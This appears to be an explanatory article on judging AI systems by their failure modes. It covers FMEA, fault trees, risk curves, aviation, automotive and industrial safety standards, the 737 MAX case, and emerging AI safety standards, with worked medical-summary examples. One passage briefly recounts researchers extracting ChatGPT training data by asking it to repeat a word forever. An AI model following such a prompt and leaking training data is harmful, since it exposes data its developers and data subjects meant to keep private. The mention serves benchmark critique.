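# Evaluating AI systems by their failure modes rather than success rates

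## What a success rate leaves out

Failure-mode evaluation tests AI systems by starting from the ways they can go wrong. Its methods come from safety-critical engineering, the design of aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors and other systems whose failures can kill people. Engineers in these fields list the ways a design can fail, then judge how bad each failure would be, how often it would happen, and whether anyone would notice it in time to act.

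Most AI testing measures only how often a system succeeds. A developer runs the system on a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of test data together with a metric, the rule for scoring outputs. The result is usually a single number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks to study agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools over several steps. One of these benchmarks, GAIA, has a validation set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. An agent that completes 99 of them has a success rate of 60%. People also call this figure accuracy when each task has one correct answer.

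The score gives no further detail about the 66 failed tasks. Some may have ended in a badly formatted answer and others in a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can also have the same accuracy when one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. The difference matters because users can learn not to give the predictable agent the tasks it gets wrong. The percentage also doesn't show whether rewording a request would have changed the result, or whether the agent's confidence dropped when it was about to fail.

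### The vocabulary of failure

Suppose an AI system reads patients' medical records and writes a one-page summary for the doctor before each appointment. One day, a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy.

Leaving out a drug allergy is a failure mode, which is one way the system can fail to do its job. Stating the wrong dose is another, and so is returning a blank page. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines a failure mode as the manner in which a failure is observed, and distinguishes it from the failure's cause. The allergy might be missing because the record was too long and the software cut off the end, or because the allergy appeared only in a scanned letter that the system could not read. These causes need different fixes, even though the doctor sees the same omission.

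An effect is a consequence of the failure, and the standard traces effects upward through the system. The local effect is a summary without an allergy line. At the next level, the doctor prescribes penicillin. The end effect is the patient's severe reaction.

Severity is how bad the consequences are. The Department of Defense used four categories: catastrophic (a possible death or the loss of a weapon system), critical, marginal and minor (no more than an unscheduled repair). Each failure is rated by its worst potential consequence. Leaving an allergy out of a summary would count as catastrophic even if most of the patients affected never received the drug they were allergic to, while misspelling a street name would be minor. Occurrence is how often the failure mode arises per summary, hour or other unit of use.

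Detectability is how likely someone or something is to notice a failure before it does harm. The rating scales run in the opposite direction, so a high detection rating means the failure is hard to detect. A blank page is easy to detect, but a fluent summary with one line missing gives the doctor no reason to look again. If no other check catches the omission, the result is a silent failure, one that no person or system flags before it takes effect. A safe state is a condition in which a failed system does no further harm. For the summariser, that could mean showing no summary and opening the full record with a note asking the doctor to read it, which takes the doctor ten more minutes. But the system can only do this if something has detected that the summary is bad, so a safe state is little help against a silent failure.

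The 1980 standard states that it does not apply to software, so applying its vocabulary to AI goes beyond its intended scope. Most of the terms still work well, but "cause" is harder to apply. In the standard, causes are physical and chemical processes, design defects and misapplied parts, and nobody can inspect a language model and identify a worn component.

### Two systems and their losses

Suppose that a clinic has to choose between two summarisers. System A is right 95% of the time, and each of its errors costs 1 unit, roughly the trouble of looking a fact up again. System B is right 97% of the time. Most of its errors also cost 1, but 0.1% of its outputs contain an error that costs 1,000. The expected loss per summary is the sum, over the kinds of error, of frequency times cost:

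System A: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

System B: (0.001 × 1,000) + (0.029 × 1) = 1.029

System B has the better success rate but about twenty times the expected loss. About 97% of that loss comes from one summary in a thousand.

The ranking depends on the severity of the bad error, which a count of errors doesn't measure. If the loss from a bad error were c instead of 1,000, System B's expected loss would be 0.001c + 0.029, which equals System A's 0.05 when c is 21. Below that, the clinic should buy System B. Detection can also reverse the choice. Suppose the loss is still 1,000, but a pharmacist checks the summaries at no extra cost and reduces the loss from each bad error caught to 1, the same as an ordinary error. System B then becomes the better purchase once the pharmacist catches about 98% of bad errors. So a buyer needs to know the severity, occurrence and detectability of each kind of error,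 and can't get any of these from the two success rates.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Expected loss improves on a success rate and matches a common engineering definition of risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. But expected loss is also a single number, and Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the formula misleading. Multiplying can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. An error that causes a loss of 1,000 in one summary out of a thousand adds 1 to the expected loss per summary, and so does a flaw that causes a loss of 1 in every summary. A clinic can budget for the small, regular loss but may not survive the large one.

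Their alternative starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer forms a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can then sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downward. Provided that the scenarios do not overlap, this gives the chance of a loss at least as large as any given amount, which Kaplan and Garrick plot as a "risk curve". For the two summarisers the curve has only two steps:

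| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 97% |
| Expected loss per summary | 0.05 | 1.029 |
| Chance of a loss of 1 or more | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of a loss of 1,000 or more | 0% | 0.1% |

The risk curves cross because System B is safer against small losses and System A is safer against large ones. The table also shows that a success rate is 100% minus the chance of any loss, so it gives only the left-hand end of the risk curve.

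Kaplan and Garrick thought even a single curve was not enough, because analysts are unsure of the numbers that go into it. They want a family of curves to express that uncertainty. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. A few hundred test summaries would give the clinic a decent estimate of the frequency of common errors, but for the one-in-a-thousand error it would still rely largely on probability, in the sense of a degree of belief.

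Any list of scenarios may leave some out. Critics raised this objection to an early study of reactor accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point. They proposed adding an entry for everything not yet thought of and giving it a probability too. They noted that the alternatives to building a reactor also have unlisted scenarios. Adding such an entry looks less useful for AI systems that accept any text. Eriksson and colleagues describe how researchers in 2023 asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and got back several megabytes of its training data. It is hard to see what evidence an analyst could have used beforehand to decide how much probability to reserve for something like that.

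Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by severity, yet Rabanser and colleagues credit them for an AI safety score that does this. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity, with weights of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose that every error by the two summarisers counts as a violation, low for the ordinary errors and high for the bad ones. System A then scores 0.988 and System B 0.992. System B, the dangerous one, scores higher because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. The paper partly guards against this problem by leaving safety out of its overall reliability average, on the ground that averaging hides rare catastrophes.

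### Where the methods came from

Evaluating systems by their failure modes relies mostly on two techniques from the middle of the twentieth century. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work from the bottom up, listing how each part of a system can fail, why, and with what result. *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body IEEE, traces the method to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 1949. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, accepts the date but warns that the literature disagrees about the year and the originator. Some authors credit Ford with inventing the method in 1977, when Ford and Toyota were already using it. The cover of the 1980 military standard lists predecessors from 1974 and 1977 but none from 1949, so the 1949 date rests on later accounts.

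The origin of the fault tree is better documented. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down through the combinations of faults that could cause it. The risk of accidentally launching a Minuteman nuclear missile prompted the method. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, credits the concept to a Bell Telephone Laboratories report dated September 15, 1962. Ericson's (1999) slides on the history of the technique name H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs and date their work to around 1961. A later Boeing handbook, *Fault Tree for Safety*, describes how the company's engineers adapted the method to aircraft.

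In the Minuteman plan, a fault added more to the calculated chance of a launch the longer it could stay hidden. The plan's ground rules counted a fault that normal maintenance would find and repair as present for 48 hours. If detection shut a subsystem down, the fault counted only until the shutdown. A fault that only periodic tests could reveal counted for the whole interval between tests and then until repair or shutdown. A fault that escaped all monitoring counted for the full maintenance period.

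The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) made fault trees part of a full risk assessment for nuclear power. Critics complained that it missed some scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick thought its risk curves were probably the best known. One of its charts plots how often air crashes, dam failures and other man-made accidents happen against the number of people they kill.

### The case for a single score

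The success rate is still a useful measure. It is easy to obtain, and Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can run benchmarks repeatedly while they build a model to get frequent signals of how it is doing. It also lets developers compare systems, since every system faces the same tasks under the same scoring rule. Two teams that each drew up their own list of failure modes would have trouble saying whose system was safer.

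A plain count also spares the tester from judging how much harm each error would do. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether customers will use it to summarise medical records or film reviews, and an omission that could kill in one setting is trivial in the other. Counting errors leaves that judgement to people who know the use. This is a real advantage, but it is easy to overstate, because counting all errors equally still assigns them weights. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from the literature that no benchmark is neutral.

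Success rates have also tracked real progress, including some progress in safety. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, each provider's most capable model was also its best at following the rules. One study in the review by Eriksson and colleagues found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability. The researchers who ran the study worried that developers would pass off ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety while serious faults remained, though a defender of the single score could take the same result to mean that the extra tests add little.

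The review covers about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorts their criticisms into nine groups, from careless data collection and commercial pressure to gaming and tests that quickly become too easy for new models. Some of these criticisms cast doubt on whether a success rate even counts successes correctly. One model appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drain doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when the researchers removed the images with drains. In another study, no more than ten of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with repeated runs or a report of statistical significance.

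One criticism of benchmarks is that most reveal little or nothing about how a model fails. In an earlier survey quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that ranking models by one quality number is "easy and actionable" but argue that understanding when and why models fail matters much more. Understanding failures becomes more important as scores approach 100%, because only the few remaining errors then distinguish one system from another.

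The review's selection of papers was biased, as its authors acknowledge. They started with well-cited critical papers, followed the citations outward, and kept only work that was mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. The review can therefore show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are. Several of the problems, such as leaked test data and poor documentation, would be just as serious in a test built around failures. The review therefore concludes only that benchmarks cannot be the sole, or even the main, basis for the safety assurances that policy makers are asking for.

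## What safety standards ask of a system that can fail

Makers of aircraft, cars and chemical plants have had to give safety assurances for decades. The standards they follow start from the harm that a particular failure could do, and set no pass mark for average performance. The worse the harm, the rarer the failure must be, and the less a manufacturer may depend on equipment whose faults stay hidden. Industries differ in how they express these requirements and in how much they rely on a person to notice a problem and step in.

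### Aircraft systems

A US regulation, § 25.1309, sets safety requirements for the systems on large passenger aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, describes one accepted way to comply. The manufacturer lists the aircraft's "failure conditions", the situations that one or more failures could produce, and assigns each to a severity class. The class determines how often, on average, the condition may arise per flight hour.

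| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

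The FAA intends these limits as orders of magnitude. They apply to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with fifty possible catastrophic failures is allowed a rate of one in a billion flight hours for each of them. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no manufacturer could confirm such a rate by flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures together. It then assumed an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ for each.

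These inputs were rough, and the FAA does not accept the calculation alone as proof. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The manufacturer must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic.

The rules account for detectability by restricting "latent" failures, the FAA's term for silent ones. For example, a seized backup valve has no effect until the main valve fails too, and then the aircraft has no working valve. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical, preferably by adding a monitor that warns the crew. For those that remain, one accepted limit is that the failure rate multiplied by the time the fault can stay hidden should not exceed 1/1,000. A backup valve that fails once in a million hours could therefore go 1,000 hours between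 checks. If the main valve also fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is at most about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just within the limit for catastrophic failures.

The FAA counts the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition and rates it as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Manufacturers also have to assess false alarms.

### Pilot response and the Boeing 737 MAX

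When classifying the severity of a failure, the FAA allows a manufacturer to consider whether pilots could recognise the failure and limit its effects, which can put it in a milder class. Boeing misjudged pilots' ability to do this on the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the wings were close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

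During certification, Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS as a major failure in normal flight, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise the nose-down movement and counteract it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator where pilots experienced the movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and other alerts, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a congressional committee reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had found the condition catastrophic.

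Safety standards allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and they ban outright only those designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, it could not have let the system depend on one sensor. The redesigned software compares readings from two sensors.

After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that called for clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. Under the 2024 circular that implements this requirement, a manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it and that they can act in time. It should also consider what happens if they act late or do nothing. But the FAA still thinks it isn't feasible to quantify crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer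 may assume that the pilots will take the right action.

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, typically expects a chemical plant operator to fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a figure of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures do not describe airline pilots, but they illustrate how much risk an assumption of perfect response can hide. If a major failure occurs at its limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour and crews mishandle it one time in ten, the bad outcome occurs at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophe. The clinic choosing a summariser would make Boeing's mistake if it rated a missing allergy as minor because it assumed the doctor would notice.

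### Cars

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability) and measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure happens. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable) and refers to control by the driver, not the car's electronics.

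Together the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. When none of the ratings is zero, the engineer can add them instead of looking up the level in the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sponsored research that used this part of the standard to derive safety requirements for lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. If such a system could steer the car out of its lane on a motorway, an engineer might rate the severity S3 and the exposure E4. If drivers keep their hands on the wheel and most of them could correct the steering, a controllability rating of C2 would be reasonable, and the total of 9 gives ASIL C. But if the system works so well that drivers stop watching the road,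 controllability worsens to C3 and the hazard moves up to ASIL D, so a better success rate can call for stricter engineering.

### Industrial protection systems

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a general standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people from hazards. Several industries, including the car industry, have based their own standards on it. The commission's basic guide (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover by 5 mm, the protection system must cut the motor and stop the blade within one second. How reliable the system must be depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often workers lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. The example requires safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a scale from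 1 to 4.

Each level has a range of allowed failure probabilities. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives the ranges below. Intertek (2026), a testing company, takes the same figures from the 2010 edition of the standard.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
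| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The "on demand" column applies to protection that has to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column applies to protection that acts more often or runs continuously, as in railway signalling. A shutdown system with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 band and fails once in 200 demands on average. With one demand a year, it fails to prevent a hazardous event about once in 200 years.

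The bands stop at 10⁻⁵ per demand because smaller figures are hard to believe. Lundteigen considers them unrealistic and notes that some industries rule out SIL 4. Older texts can be misleading on this limit; one HSE page, written while parts of the standard were still in draft, allows claims down to 10⁻⁶ per demand.

### Diagnostic coverage

A protection system can meet its target by failing rarely or by noticing quickly that it has failed. Engineers measure the noticing with diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects itself. A dangerous failure is one that stops the protection from working. If λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the system's checks detect, and λDU is the rate of those they miss, then:

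Diagnostic coverage = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

Take a sensor with one dangerous failure per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 90% coverage. The automatic checks catch nine failures in ten, which leaves 10⁻⁷ per hour undetected. These remaining failures stay in place until a proof test, a periodic test meant to find what the automatic checks miss. Until then, as HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains, the chance that the system has already failed keeps growing. With one test a year (8,760 hours), it climbs from zero to about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ just before the next test. A demand can come at any point in the year, so the average is half of that:

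10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per demand

This result is in the SIL 3 band. If the sensor broke just as often, its failure probability would be 4.4 × 10⁻³ with no automatic checks, in the SIL 2 band, and 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% coverage, in the SIL 4 band.

The calculation ignores repair time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2012) points engineers to the standard's fuller formulas, which include it. If every repair takes eight hours, this adds 10⁻⁶ × 8 = 8 × 10⁻⁶, which hardly changes the result.

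A more serious problem is that proof tests miss things. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which nobody can test without destroying them, and notes that workers can't test some other parts in the usual way while the plant is running. Suppose that the yearly test finds only 80% of the sensor's hidden failures and the rest remain until the company replaces the sensor after ten years. The average then becomes:

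(0.8 × 4.4 × 10⁻⁴) + (0.2 × 10⁻⁷ × 87,600 / 2) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³

The sensor has dropped to the SIL 2 band, and more than two thirds of its failure probability now comes from the few faults that no test covers.

IEC 61508 also sets a minimum amount of spare hardware because, as Lundteigen explains, engineers may be too optimistic about failure rates. The amount depends on the "safe failure fraction", the share of all failures that are either harmless to safety or detected. A detected failure counts only if the operator can fix it quickly or the system moves to a safe state. The amount also depends on how well engineers understand the device. Simple switches and valves generally qualify as type A, with known failure modes and predictable behaviour. Controllers that run software are usually type B, because nobody can be certain of having found all their failure modes. A single type B device with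 a safe failure fraction between 90% and 99% can reach only SIL 2, whatever its calculated failure probability. If the sensor in the example ran software, it would need a second sensor to qualify for SIL 3.

### Failures with no broken part

These calculations describe hardware that works until something breaks. A learned component is software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and it can fail even when nothing is broken. Suppose a car's camera system overlooks a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. The camera, processor and software all work as they did when the car left the factory, but the system never learned to recognise a person who looks like that.

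Such a failure is hard to put into the formulas. The sensor's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour depends mostly on the sensor, but the pedestrian detector's rate depends on who crosses the road, so it can change when the car moves to another city. Diagnostic coverage is also hard to claim. A self-test can compare the contents of a memory chip with a stored value, but the car has no stored answer for whether a person is ahead. A yearly proof test on the same images would give the same result every year, even if the streets had changed.

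The standards do cover systematic faults, which are failures caused by mistakes in specification or design. They address these mainly through rules about how people work. IEC 61508 requires more thorough documentation, project management and testing at higher safety integrity levels. Manufacturers cannot test every state a complex aircraft system might enter, so the FAA similarly requires them to show that their requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them. This is a problem for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in pixels what a person looks like. The training data partly takes the place of that specification, and it may lack cases such as a person carrying a mirror.

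IEC 61508 also allows manufacturers to use a long operating history as evidence that a system needs less spare hardware. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which a thousand devices running continuously would take 3.4 years to collect. A software upgrade can invalidate that history, so a developer who retrains a model every few months might never accumulate enough.

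This is arguably a familiar problem. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. As Lundteigen recounts, they objected that software was less transparent than relays, that its faults could stay hidden for years and that updates could introduce new ones. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and manufacturers now routinely certify programmable devices. The IEC acknowledged in its guide that engineers cannot in practice determine every failure mode of a complex electronic system or test all its behaviour.

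Learned components may follow the same path, but the methods that made programmable controllers acceptable rely on people who can read the program and compare it with its specification. Engineers can't get the same understanding by inspecting the numbers inside a neural network. In aviation, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* starts from the position that existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI, and analyses the gaps in preparation for a new one.

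### Standards for AI and automated systems

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned. These hazards can come from the limits of sensors and algorithms or from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while the car steers. Developers look for conditions, such as low sun or unusual road markings, that could turn one of these limits into a hazard. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They have to search for unknown ones through testing and analysis until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard gives developers more to do about unknown hazards than Kaplan and Garrick's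 extra entry for everything not yet thought of, but developers must still judge when they have searched enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component and manage training and test data as carefully as other safety-related parts of the design. They also have to build an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitor the component after release. In the pedestrian example, an assessor could ask which kinds of pedestrian the training data covers and how the developer would discover a kind that the data missed.

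ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It classifies AI technology by how far existing safety standards can be applied to it. The easiest class needs only those standards, the next needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the hardest. A separate scale describes the AI's role, from taking part in a safety function to having no influence on safety. One option in the report is to surround the AI with conventional software that keeps its behaviour within safe limits. A developer could then apply the existing standards in full to the conventional software.

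UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that developers might otherwise overlook, and an independent assessor checks the argument. It sets no maximum failure rate. Developers choose their own measures of safety and must keep checking them once the product is in use, to catch wrong assumptions. This flexibility suits new technology, but it makes products harder to compare than they would be with SIL ratings.

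Aviation has taken longer. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reported that the committee had finished its seventh draft and invited comments from members and non-members. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, so a manufacturer should check with either body whether the final text is out before relying on a draft. EUROCAE has scheduled supporting information for June 2027, along with an analysis of what the guidelines lack for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial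 and error.

Manufacturers, regulators and academics all contributed to the aviation committee's work. Because they agreed on the requirements, a buyer can see what the profession thinks a careful developer should do, and an assessor has something definite to check. Only experience can show whether the requirements prevent accidents. The FAA keeps its Concorde-era limits because aircraft designed under them, with fail-safe techniques, have been acceptably safe in service. The standards for AI are too new to have a comparable record, so compliance with them does not yet show that the requirements work for AI.

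## Failure mode and effects analysis of AI systems

All of these standards depend on a list of the ways a system can fail. A team doing a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) makes this list one part of the system at a time and rates each failure to decide which to deal with first. The team can do this before there is a working system to test.

### The steps of an FMEA

Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI system to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The system writes each draft from the patient's notes, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it.

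The team first lists the system's functions, such as recording the patient's medicines and naming any tests still to come. It then writes down the failure modes of each function, which it can find by asking whether the system could leave something out, get it wrong, make something up, or produce nothing at all. Next, it records the causes and effects of each failure. For example, the draft might include a blood thinner that doctors had stopped, because the system copied the medicines from the day of admission. The family doctor might then renew the prescription and cause the patient to bleed.

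The team rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence and detection. The detection scale is easy to get backwards because a high rating means the failure is hard to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection scale that runs from least to most likely to be detected. Used as written, that scale would raise the priority of the failures that are easiest to catch.

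Many occurrence scales count failures over time, so a failure's rating depends on how much the system is used. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined hospital analyses in which a rating of 5 meant one occurrence every six months and a 9 meant one every three or four days. If software makes an error in one of every 10,000 summaries, a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year would see the error about once a year and give it a low rating. A company that sells the software to 200 such hospitals would see it about every two days. Rating the error by its frequency per summary avoids this problem.

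Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. The team starts with the highest. A short worksheet for the discharge summaries might look like this, with invented ratings for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List medicines | Includes a blood thinner that doctors stopped | System copies the admission list | Patient bleeds | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
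| Explain the diagnosis | Uses terms the patient can't follow | Notes are full of jargon | Patient is confused and phones the ward | 4 | 7 | 8 | 224 |
| Name tests still to come | Omits a pending biopsy result | Result is not yet in the notes | Late diagnosis | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| List allergies | Omits a penicillin allergy | Allergy appears only in a scanned letter | Severe allergic reaction | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |
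| Produce a draft | Returns nothing | Server times out | Doctor writes the summary by hand | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The jargon gets an 8 for detection because doctors are so used to these terms that they may not notice them, while the empty draft gets a 1 because anyone would notice it.

The team then chooses an action for the most urgent failures and rates them again. For the blood thinner, it might add a program that compares the draft with the pharmacy's discharge prescription and highlights any difference. Severity stays at 9 because a bleed would be just as bad, and occurrence stays at 4 because the AI system makes the mistake as often as before. If the detection rating falls from 7 to 2, the RPN drops from 252 to 72. The new rating is only a prediction until someone tests whether doctors act on the highlighted differences. The hospital procedure in *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*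 includes testing the redesigned process and planning how to maintain the improvement. The team in that study had to agree unanimously on every score, so the scores don't show how much its members disagreed at first.

Some of the ratings can come from data. TechTarget reported on a hospital tool that wrote 1,274 daily summaries over ten weeks. Physicians who gave safety feedback on 100 summaries judged that about 88% of the unedited ones had no potential for harm, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Figures like these could help a team rate common errors, but not rare ones.

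### Problems with the risk priority number

In the worksheet, the missing allergy is the only failure with the highest severity rating, yet it ranks fourth out of five, below the jargon. Multiplying the ratings is part of the problem, though the team could also dispute the individual ratings.

The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings assumes that it is. A failure rated 10 × 1 × 10 and another rated 5 × 5 × 4 both score 100, although the first could kill someone and the second could not. The tie depends entirely on the numbers used to label the levels. If the team relabelled the severity scale so that each step doubled the number, from 1 up to 512, the levels would stay in the same order, but the first failure would score 5,120 and the second 320.

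Shebl and colleagues list further faults, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and the second-highest is 900. Scores of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations of ratings, which may carry quite different risks. Small changes in ratings can also affect equal scores unevenly. Failures rated 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 (severity first) both score 192, but raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second.

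Adding the ratings, as engineers can do for automotive safety integrity levels, would be sounder if every step on a scale multiplied the real quantity by the same factor. But on the hospital occurrence scale, the three steps from 5 to 8 (once a month) together make a failure six times as frequent, while the single step from 8 to 9 makes it more than eight times as frequent.

In 2019 the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, dropped the RPN from their joint FMEA handbook, mainly because it gives the three ratings equal weight, so a dangerous failure can rank below a trivial one. They replaced it with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table that puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must identify an action or document why the existing controls are enough.

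On the discharge worksheet, the blood thinner error and the missing allergy would both get high priority, the jargon and the biopsy would get medium, and the empty draft would get low. The blood thinner error would stay at high priority even after the team added the pharmacy check, because the system would still make a dangerous mistake fairly often and rely on someone to catch it. Under the RPN, the same check made the problem look mostly solved.

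The table gives the 10 × 1 × 10 failure a low priority because, in the handbook, an occurrence rating of 1 means that the design has made the cause impossible. An engineer can sometimes claim that for a plug that fits only one socket, but it's hard to see how anyone could claim it for an omission by a language model. With an occurrence rating of 2, the same failure gets a high priority.

The action priority corrects the arithmetic, but it uses the same three ratings. The new table doesn't help if the team has guessed those ratings badly or left a failure off the list.

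### Two teams, one process

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two groups of staff from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust to test whether different teams produce the same analysis. Each group separately carried out an FMEA on how the hospitals prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups mapped the process in much the same way but found largely different failures and disagreed about severity (*Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, 2009).

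The researchers then compared the results with other evidence, as Shebl and colleagues reported in 2012. One of them spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards and saw the same main steps that the groups had mapped. But a consultant who had not taken part noticed that the groups' lists of failures left out important ones, including failures to check for allergies.

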